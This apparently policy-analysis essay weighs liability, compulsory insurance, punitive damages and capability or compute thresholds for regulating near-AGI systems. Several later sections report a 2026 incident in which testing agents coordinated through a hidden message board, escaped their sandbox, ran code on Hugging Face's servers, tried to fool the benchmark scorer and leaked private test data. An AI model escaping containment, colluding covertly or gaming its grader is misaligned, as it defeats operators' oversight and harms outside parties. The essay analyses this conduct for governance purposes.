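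Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates made the same complaint. Anthropic's head of federal affairs responded that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms, but this does not commit Anthropic to dropping the requirement that a risk be imminent.

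## Would liability and rules on uses be enough?

Some people think the law should deal with harm from AI after it happens, as courts usually do with other harms. Nobody would then need to forecast a catastrophe, test a model for dangerous abilities or decide whether it is generally intelligent. If somebody harmed others with AI, the law would punish that person or make whoever was at fault pay. Legislators could add rules for particular uses, such as diagnosing patients or screening job applicants, and those rules would apply equally to a simple program and a superintelligent one.

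The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a prominent advocate of relying on liability and rules on uses. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the firm writes, "Regulating development is a bank shot; regulating harm aims straight at the target." The firm invests in AI startups and would profit from lighter rules on building models, but some of its arguments appeal to people who are much less enthusiastic about AI.

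### The case for waiting

Existing law covers many of the harms people worry about. Fraud law applies to someone who uses a chatbot to commit fraud, and civil rights law applies to an employer whose software discriminates. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (2025) asks Congress to confirm this and to give enforcement agencies the money and technical staff to bring cases. Developers face lawsuits too. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability, the law of compensation for wrongful injuries, as America's default way of governing frontier AI.

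Such lawsuits can also reveal information. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) discusses the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after an OpenAI chatbot allegedly encouraged him. His family's lawyers allege in the complaint that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. They could bring that claim without a statute defining a dangerous model.

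Uses are also easier to define than intelligence. An employer knows whether it screens applicants with software, and a court can find out without a list of cognitive tasks or a formula for combining scores. A speaker on an a16z podcast in January 2026 argued that use is the only thing lawmakers can specify, because every past definition of AI now looks silly. Rules on uses can also address large-scale discrimination and other gradual harms that capability tests miss.

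The third argument is historical. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) points out that no single law governs how computers are built. Ball made a similar point in his debate with Tegmark, saying that health inspectors regulate a sandwich shop but nobody regulates the computers it uses to order ham. The blog post *How should AI be regulated?* recounts a comparison by Andrew Ng, an AI researcher with a stake in several AI startups. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng would regulate those products, not the motor. The post also summarizes an argument by the AGI skeptics Narayanan and Kapoor that forcing developers to make models refuse dangerous requests may obstruct honest users without stopping determined criminals.

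The history only partly supports their argument. American export controls restricted general-purpose computers by their speed, and federal law requires a license or permit to buy explosives, which miners and demolition crews use for ordinary work. Legislatures tend to leave a general-purpose tool alone when society can bear its worst misuse. The comparison with motors therefore assumes an answer to the main question of how bad the worst misuse of AI could be.

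Even a16z's roadmap takes some account of capability. It suggests that a government office test models for their usefulness in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and for their ability to evade human control. It would also exempt "less powerful models" from a proposed disclosure rule, which would require someone to measure how powerful each model is.

### Shavell's four conditions

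*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors for choosing between lawsuits after a harm and safety rules before it: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability works well when the people taking a risk understand it better than officials do, because they can then choose the cheapest precautions. AI developers know far more about their models than any regulator, which seems to favor liability. But Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, since whatever they find could help a future plaintiff. This happens in other industries too, but it matters more in AI because so much of the expertise is inside a few companies, and even they do not yet understand the most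 severe risks well.

Liability also deters less when the person at fault might never face a lawsuit. If a terrorist plans an epidemic with a downloaded model, the developer has no record of the conversation, and investigators may never learn which model helped. Even the origin of an epidemic can be hard to establish, and people still dispute how COVID-19 began. When Ball said that the developer of a harmful superintelligence would face common law liability, Tegmark objected that if humanity were extinct, there would be nobody left to compensate.

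The cost of administering liability or regulation matters less for frontier AI than for most activities. Courts spend money only on accidents that happen, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless people alike. Relying on courts therefore saves a lot when there are millions of drivers, but little when there are only a handful of frontier developers. A slow review could still hurt people waiting to use a model.

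The remaining condition is that the defendant can pay, and liability meets it least well in a catastrophe. Liability works much better for everyday harms, since someone libeled by a chatbot usually knows who made it, and the developer can afford the damages. Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators misjudge risks and defendants sometimes avoid paying.

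### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, which is somewhat less than the world produces in a year. The expected cost is $10 billion. If the developer is worth $500 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $50 million, or 0.5% of that cost. A $1 billion precaution that removed the danger would be worth ten times its price to society, but a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

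The developer also gains nothing from making the disaster smaller. If selling the model only to vetted customers cut the damage from $100 trillion to $1 trillion, the developer would still go bankrupt, so its expected loss would still be $50 million. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and the leading advocate of liability for AI catastrophes, acknowledges in Noema that once a harm is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether it gets bigger. Greater wealth helps only a little. A company worth $3 trillion would expect to lose $300 million from the $100 trillion disaster, which is 3% of the expected harm.

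The type of liability has some effect on which precautions a developer takes. Under strict liability the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, and under negligence it pays only if it was careless. Suppose the developer's expected loss is $50 million, and a $40 million precaution would halve the chance of disaster and count in court as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer only $25 million in expected loss, so it isn't worth buying. Under negligence, it removes the full $50 million and is worth buying. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason. Neither rule would persuade the developer to spend $1 billion to avoid a $50 million expected loss.

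The prospect of bankruptcy can even make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused a ruinous harm and is waiting for the verdict. It has little left to lose, so it may race to build a more powerful system, hoping to earn enough to survive.

Executives care about more than money. Ball doubted that OpenAI, Anthropic or their competitors would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. He may be right about most of them, but they would hold back out of conscience or fear, not because of the damages a court might award.

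In the debate, which Shapira published, Ball himself conceded that liability would not be enough for the worst catastrophes. He said that if someone used a model to make a pandemic that caused $100 trillion in damages, a lawsuit would "bankrupt OpenAI" without fully compensating the victims. If everybody died, he said, "common law liability does not help you".

Ball would rather control chokepoints in the physical world than regulate models, for example by making companies that manufacture DNA to order check whether a customer is trying to build a pathogen. Such checks are a good idea whatever else a legislature does, because they work no matter which model the customer consulted. But this approach only works where there is a chokepoint, and an AI system doesn't need to order physical materials to break into a power company's network or copy itself onto other people's computers.

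Some of a16z's proposals would weaken deterrence further. The firm wants courts to presume that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce, unless the developer was clearly at fault. That makes sense for fraud, where the culprit has money and freedom to lose, but it would not deter a terrorist who expects to die in the attack. The firm also asks lawmakers to consider capping damages, to protect small developers and lower their insurance costs. With a cap of $1 billion, the expected loss in the example would fall from $50 million to $100,000.

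### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance, as with cars, is the usual remedy for defendants that cannot pay. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) summarizes his proposal to make developers buy insurance before they train or deploy an advanced system. Insurers would be more cautious than developers and could refuse to cover careless ones. The amount of cover required would rise with the system's dangerous capabilities, forecast before training and measured before deployment. The proposal would therefore need the capability tests that supporters of liability hope to avoid.

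*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) develops the idea in detail. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the idea, but it has a precedent in nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Trout would require a few leading AI developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, and would forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars at a steep price. Above about $500 million the market would probably fail, so the government would have to push developers to set up a jointly owned insurer or force existing insurers to share the risk.

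These sums are tiny compared with the harm in the example. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of coverage. The entire surplus of American property and casualty insurers is around $1.1 trillion, about a ninetieth of $100 trillion. An insurer that wrote a $2 billion policy would have an expected loss of only $200,000 from the one-in-10,000 disaster, so it would have even less at stake than the developer.

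Trout accepts that nobody can commercially insure against extinction, but hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes will also prevent the largest one. This is plausible for biological weapons, since a safeguard that stops an attack on a town might well stop an attack on a continent. It is less plausible for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist its operators, because there might be no smaller catastrophe for insurers to guard against. Insurers also have a bad record with dangers they have not thought of. They had not priced in an attack on the scale of September 11, 2001, and afterwards affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the government stepped in.

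Trout also suggests that the government could charge developers for risks that no private company will insure. In the example the premium would be $10 billion. For extinction this would be a tax, since nobody would be left to make a claim, but it could still change a developer's behavior because the developer would pay in advance. The premium would be hard to set, because an official who put the chance at one in 1,000 would charge $100 billion, while one who put it at one in 100,000 would charge $1 billion. The government would again be acting on a disputed forecast of harm.

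### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that reveals a risk of a much worse one. These damages, which are paid on top of compensation, would make the developer pay for the larger risk before a catastrophe could leave it unable to pay.

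In the running example, the developer should expect to pay $10 billion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the same flaw will first cause a minor accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. The court would then have to award $100 billion in punitive damages, because 10% of $100 billion is $10 billion. A developer worth $500 billion could pay that. If the chance of a warning accident were 2%, the award would have to be $500 billion, the developer's entire worth. Below 2%, the developer could not pay enough, and if the catastrophe came without warning, the developer would pay nothing.

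Weil admits that the scheme would not work very well if decision-makers expected warnings to be rare, and that it could give companies a strong incentive to eliminate the warnings while doing little to prevent the catastrophe. A developer might, for instance, train a model not to make the small, embarrassing mistakes that lead to lawsuits. To counter this, he would award the damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A court would need considerable technical knowledge to judge whether a case met that condition.

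American law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for calculating them from harms that never occurred. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the warning accident did $100 million of damage, an award of $100 billion would be a thousand times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the plan, but a statute would face the same constitutional objection.

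Legal scholars who take catastrophic risk seriously disagree about how much to rely on liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argued against treating it as a stopgap until regulators arrive, and Harvard College's listing for a talk he gave there in February 2026 still calls liability the "central pillar". Ramakrishnan wrote in The Wall Street Journal in September 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. But in 2026 he wrote that they "are now emerging", and called for laws that make developers investigate their risks and let independent experts or officials check the work.

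### Harm before any use begins

Rules on uses have a further gap that insurance would not fill. They apply when somebody puts a system to work, for instance in a hospital or a hiring office, so they don't cover a model that a company is still training. During that time a thief could steal the model, or the model could get out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The company could also use it privately to build a more dangerous successor.

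Liability covers some of this. Ramakrishnan explains that product liability does not extend to a model that escapes during internal use, but that negligence does, so victims could sue. They would have to prove that the developer was careless. A lawsuit also does nothing to stop an escape in progress, and stopping it is what matters if the harm is too large to compensate.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems mainly by purpose, with strict duties for those used in areas such as hiring and education. This approach was poorly suited to models that could be used for all of these purposes and many others, and legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act.

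A legislature could try to close the gap by declaring training or internal testing a regulated use. It would have to specify which training it meant, because thousands of companies train spam filters and sales-forecasting models, and nobody wants to inspect them all. That would require a compute threshold, a forecast of the model's capabilities, or a test of how much the company spends.

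## What happens to a system just short of general intelligence under each rule?

Dean Ball's main objection to a ban on superintelligence was that it would also outlaw useful systems. In his November 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, he described a system that would have "largely solved mathematics" and made perhaps a century of progress in several sciences in five or ten years. It would also write code and reason about law better than anyone in the debate, and speed up AI research. In the transcript Shapira published, Ball guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark feared.

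The leading AI models are near-AGI systems, meaning that they match or beat experts in many fields but fail some accepted test of general intelligence. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Yet the leading models still produced work that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back.

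Ball's example is more worrying than it sounds, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all watch for models that can automate or speed up AI research and treat that ability as a danger. A capability rule copied from their frameworks could therefore regulate Ball's system even if the rule never mentioned superintelligence, but it would not cover a system that only proved theorems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

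Ball also guessed that such systems would be safe, and an incident in July 2026 bears on that. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, inside isolated virtual computers. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. They got onto the internet through the store, and by July 11 they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the agents' activity to an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company has since released.

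Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, read about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents could already produce an answer for any problem. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Some news accounts, including the one from Axios, instead describe the attack as a search for the test answers. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. They gained nothing from it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

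Ball had argued in the debate that speculation can't show whether a powerful system is safe, and that somebody has to build at least large parts of it and study it in a constrained setting. OpenAI was doing roughly that, and the setting failed to contain the models. The known damage was modest, and the models were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI puts on its products, so the incident doesn't refute Ball's forecast. But it happened less than two months before Greg Brockman suggested that a later model might mark the start of the AGI era, so a law that applied only once AGI arrived would not have covered it.

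### One agent under fourteen rules

Suppose a company trains an AI agent with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It distills the agent from a larger model by training it on private examples that the larger model generated. Another company trained the larger model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The agent is an expert programmer and can break into most corporate networks. It reads contracts and plans trips passably, but it keeps no memory after a session ends. The company had $800 million in revenue last year, spent $700 million on AI research, and sells access to the agent over the internet, with filters meant to stop criminals.

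| Rule | Does control apply? | What decides it | How the developer could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, by the ten-ability score | No | 100 points needed, and the agent gets none for storing long-term memories | Adding memory and fixing other weak abilities would bring it in |
| AGI, by OpenAI's charter | Probably not | "Most economically valuable work" | Training it for many more jobs would bring it in |
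| Sanders and Casar: comparison with humans | Arguable | Whether it beats people in most domains or tasks, in the bill as introduced; the September 3 summary asked only whether it matches or exceeds them across a broad range | Keep it poor at everything except software |
| Sanders and Casar: threat to humanity | Probably not | Whether it could carry out humanity's disempowerment | Limit how many copies run together |
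| Sanders and Casar: precursor traits | Yes, a ban | Any one of six traits, including hacking | Remove the hacking skill and every other listed trait |
| Sanders and Casar: pause on advanced AI | No | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Training with a quarter more compute would bring it in |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty | Yes, a ban | More than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Train with an eighth of the compute |
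| California, New York and Illinois | No | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Training a model more than 12 times as large in compute would bring the company in |
| EU AI Act, strict class | Not automatically | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or a decision by the Commission | Generate less private training data |
| Threshold for hacking ability | Yes, though perhaps not a ban | The test result | Remove the skill, or add safeguards if the rule accepts them |
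| Limit on pretraining loss | Probably not | How well the model predicts text after pretraining | No need, since later training doesn't count |
| Company spending | No | $1 billion a year | Spending over $300 million more would bring it in |
| Limit on expected harm | Depends on the estimate | The chance of misuse or escape | Tighten access to the agent |
| Liability | Only after harm | Proof of fault and cause | Take more care |

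The agent is dangerous because it can hack, and only three of the rules are certain to control it. The treaty does so because its compute limit is very low, and it would also ban a harmless model of the same size. The precursor list covers hacking, but it also covers a great many systems that have some other trait on the list. Only the hacking threshold targets the dangerous ability and allows a lighter control than a ban.

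One row of the table would change if the developer had trained the larger model itself. With revenue above $500 million, it would then be a large frontier developer under the three state laws, and would have to publish a safety framework and report on risks from the internal use of its models. It still wouldn't have to report separately on the agent, which is too small to count as a frontier model.

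### How the EU counts the larger model

Under the EU's AI Act, how the agent is classified depends on how much of the larger model's computing counts toward the agent's total. According to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer need not count the operations used to train the larger model, but must count those the larger model used to write private training data, including any examples the developer threw away.

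A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. If the larger model uses a trillion parameters at a time, writing a trillion tokens takes 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Adding the agent's own 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> brings the total to exactly 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's threshold, and any more would exceed it. A developer that kept only one example in ten would reach the threshold with 100 billion tokens of usable text. If somebody had already published the examples, the operations used to write them would not count, even though the agent would learn just as much from them.

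The threshold is also imprecise because the European Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations might have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over the threshold.

The rule is less clear when one company trains both models. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's life, and they mention distillation as one reason models are hard to tell apart. According to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, this means a distilled version carries the original's compute. But the guidelines also list what a developer may leave out of its compute count. That list includes the compute used to train the larger model in a distillation, with no exception for a company's own models. The specific exclusion looks like the better guide. Neither reading is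 final, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The classification would matter if the agent ever behaved as OpenAI's did. Under these rules, providers in the strict class must report serious incidents, but a provider just below the threshold does not have to. The Commission interprets the duty as covering cyberattacks and models that copy their own parameters out of a company's computers.

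### Why so many French firms have 49 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow stricter procedures for layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that more than twice as many had 49 employees as had 50. They estimated that the rules cost affected firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu attribute much of the clustering below 50 to firms that reported fewer employees than they had, rather than to firms that stayed small.

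AI developers could respond in either way. Suppose the duties that apply above 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost $20 million, and every extra 10<sup>24</sup> operations would earn a developer $4 million. A developer that had planned to use 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> would gain $12 million by crossing the threshold but pay $20 million, so it stops just short. One that had planned to use 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> would gain $40 million, so it goes ahead. The break-even point is 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Every developer whose plans fall between the threshold and that point has a reason to use fewer operations, or to count them in a way that gives a lower total.

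There is little sign so far that models are clustering just below the EU's threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Presumably the extra ability is worth more to their developers than the cost of compliance, though we can't tell from this figure how many other developers kept their models below the threshold.

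A ban would be different, because companies could not lawfully cross the line however much profit it would bring. Ball predicted that if GPT-5 were the current model, the law would allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7. Every leading company would then sell something like GPT-6 and put its money into whatever the law did not measure, such as better tools, longer reasoning or more copies working together. After a few years the market could be full of systems that were barely lawful and much more capable than the legislature had expected.

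### Making the line less sharp

A legislature can spread the duties over several steps. If the $20 million in the example were split into four charges of $5 million, a developer would give up at most 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to avoid any one of them, instead of up to 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Staying under the highest threshold also wouldn't exempt the developer from the whole law. For hacking, the steps might depend on what a model can do. A model that finds known flaws would need only a notice to the regulator, one that finds new flaws with a person's help would need outside testing and checks on customers, and one that breaks into well-defended networks alone would need permission before release. Our imagined agent would be on the top step or close to it.

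However, each step needs its own definition and test, and a small regulator may struggle to run even one test well. Steps also rely on danger growing gradually. If a modest improvement takes a model from poor to excellent at hacking, the model could skip the middle steps between tests.

Another remedy is to cover systems that people could easily modify to meet the definition. Sanders and Casar tried this in their September summary with the phrase "can easily be modified". The phrase suits the imagined agent because its main weakness is easy to fix. A customer could connect it to a program that saves notes and shows them to it at the start of each session. OpenAI's agents did something similar without help. According to OpenAI, their unauthorized communication often began when one agent left itself a note in an outside system as a form of memory.

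However, the law would need to limit what counts as "easily." A statute could give independent testers a month and 1% of the original training compute, which is 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for this agent, and treat the model as having whatever abilities they add. That would give developers a fairly clear rule, but it would miss improvements that depend on tools nobody has invented yet.

Without such a clause, customers can do training that the developer would otherwise have done itself. The European Commission says a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the imagined agent, that is about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A customer could do a great deal of useful training with less and take on none of a provider's duties. The limit also spares thousands of small firms that adapt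 models for harmless purposes, and a lower one would impose those duties on some of them.

The EU's power to designate individual models removes most of the incentive to stop just below the threshold. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations cannot be sure its model will stay out of the strict class, and an agent that can break into corporate networks is an obvious candidate for designation. But the threshold already covers tens of models, which will leave officials less time to look for dangerous ones below it. Bertuzzi also reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

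The Hawley and Blumenthal bill in the US Senate would make adjustments slower still. Its testing program covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but only Congress could put it into effect. Requiring Congress to act may be sensible, because the penalties start at $1 million a day, according to the Senate text, and a company should know in advance whether it faces them. But the process would be too slow to help much when a newly released model is alarming but falls below the threshold.

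### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, would replace the single threshold with a test of three properties. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with all three would carry strict liability, several companies could each be liable for all of the harm, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A judge could also halt clearly dangerous work.

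A developer could claim a "safe harbor", meaning ordinary liability for carelessness, by showing that its system lacks one of the properties. For example, a limited personal assistant is general and autonomous but weak. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and remains subject to existing traffic and product rules. A highly intelligent system that only answers questions is passive. Developers could claim the safe harbor more easily for systems that lack two of the properties.

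Aguirre does not expect liability to be enough for the largest risks. He would add licenses whose conditions get stricter as capability rises, from a simple notice for the least capable systems to quantitative safety guarantees before development for the most capable. He also wants hard compute caps, arguing that an outright prohibition needs a crisp definition, while managing near-AGI systems will always involve gray areas. His starting cap is 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 125 times what the imagined agent used.

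This design makes better use of the French effect than a compute threshold does. Developers who want to avoid the heaviest liability will still stop short of the line, but they must give up autonomy, breadth or power to do so, and Aguirre thinks systems without one of these are safer. A developer that stays under a compute threshold may only have found a way to build the same system with less compute.

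The imagined agent's developer would argue that it is narrow because it excels only at software, and a court might agree. The agent would then get the lenient form of liability even though it could break into most corporate networks. The drug company's virus model from the earlier example would have an even stronger claim to be narrow. Aguirre's licenses could still control both systems, but they would do so through a test of the dangerous ability rather than the combination of three properties.

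Passivity is also easy to undo. A customer can put a chatbot inside a program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and then carries out the reply. A court would have to decide whether the original developer should have expected this, which again raises the question of what counts as an easy modification. Still, a mistake about one of the three properties is usually less serious than a mistake under a ban, because it changes who is liable for harm and how strict that liability is, but doesn't by itself make a useful product illegal.

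### When a team crosses the line

All these remedies involve assessing one system at a time, but the agents in July together did what none of them would probably have managed alone. Some looked for flaws, others looked for passwords, and others coordinated the rest. OpenAI says that pooling their work gave them capabilities "well beyond" those of any individual agent.

If a task has ten steps and an agent has a one-in-ten chance of completing each, one agent working alone finishes all ten about once in ten billion tries. If 1,200 agents try separately, the chance that any of them finishes is about one in eight million. If they instead share results, with 120 agents working on each step in turn, the chance that at least one succeeds at a given step is 1 − 0.9<sup>120</sup>, or more than 99.999%, so the group almost certainly completes the task. The real gain from sharing would be smaller,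 because copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways. But someone testing a single agent would have estimated the danger as close to zero.

A capability test can account for copies working together if the testers run as many as the developer plans to run and let them communicate. That is expensive, and the developer might run more copies later. An expected-harm rule fits better in principle because it covers how people use a system as well as what one copy can do, though harm is no easier to estimate for a thousand agents than for one. Rules based on training compute don't account for extra copies, because these need no extra training.

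A team can also include more than one model. The internal research model drove the main attack on Hugging Face, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the break-in methods and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Under a law that classifies each model separately, regulators would have had to judge the two models individually, with no rule for judging the combination.

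Aguirre's proposal comes closer, because it also limits how fast a running system may compute and counts connected models and software as one system. He would require reports above 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and cap systems at 10<sup>20</sup>. If each of the 1,200 agents had eight H100 chips to itself, which is a generous assumption, together they would perform about 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second at full speed. The developer would have to report them as one system, but they would reach only a tenth of the cap.

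It would report them that way only if it knew they were connected, and OpenAI had set the agents up to work separately. A legislature could deal with this by putting the duty on whoever runs the agents, regardless of which models they use or how capable each one is. The operator would have to watch for messages between agents that should be working alone, and block any it found. OpenAI's experience suggests the rule would need to cover the operator's internal reporting too. One OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know what the board was or why it mattered. They rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by July 8.
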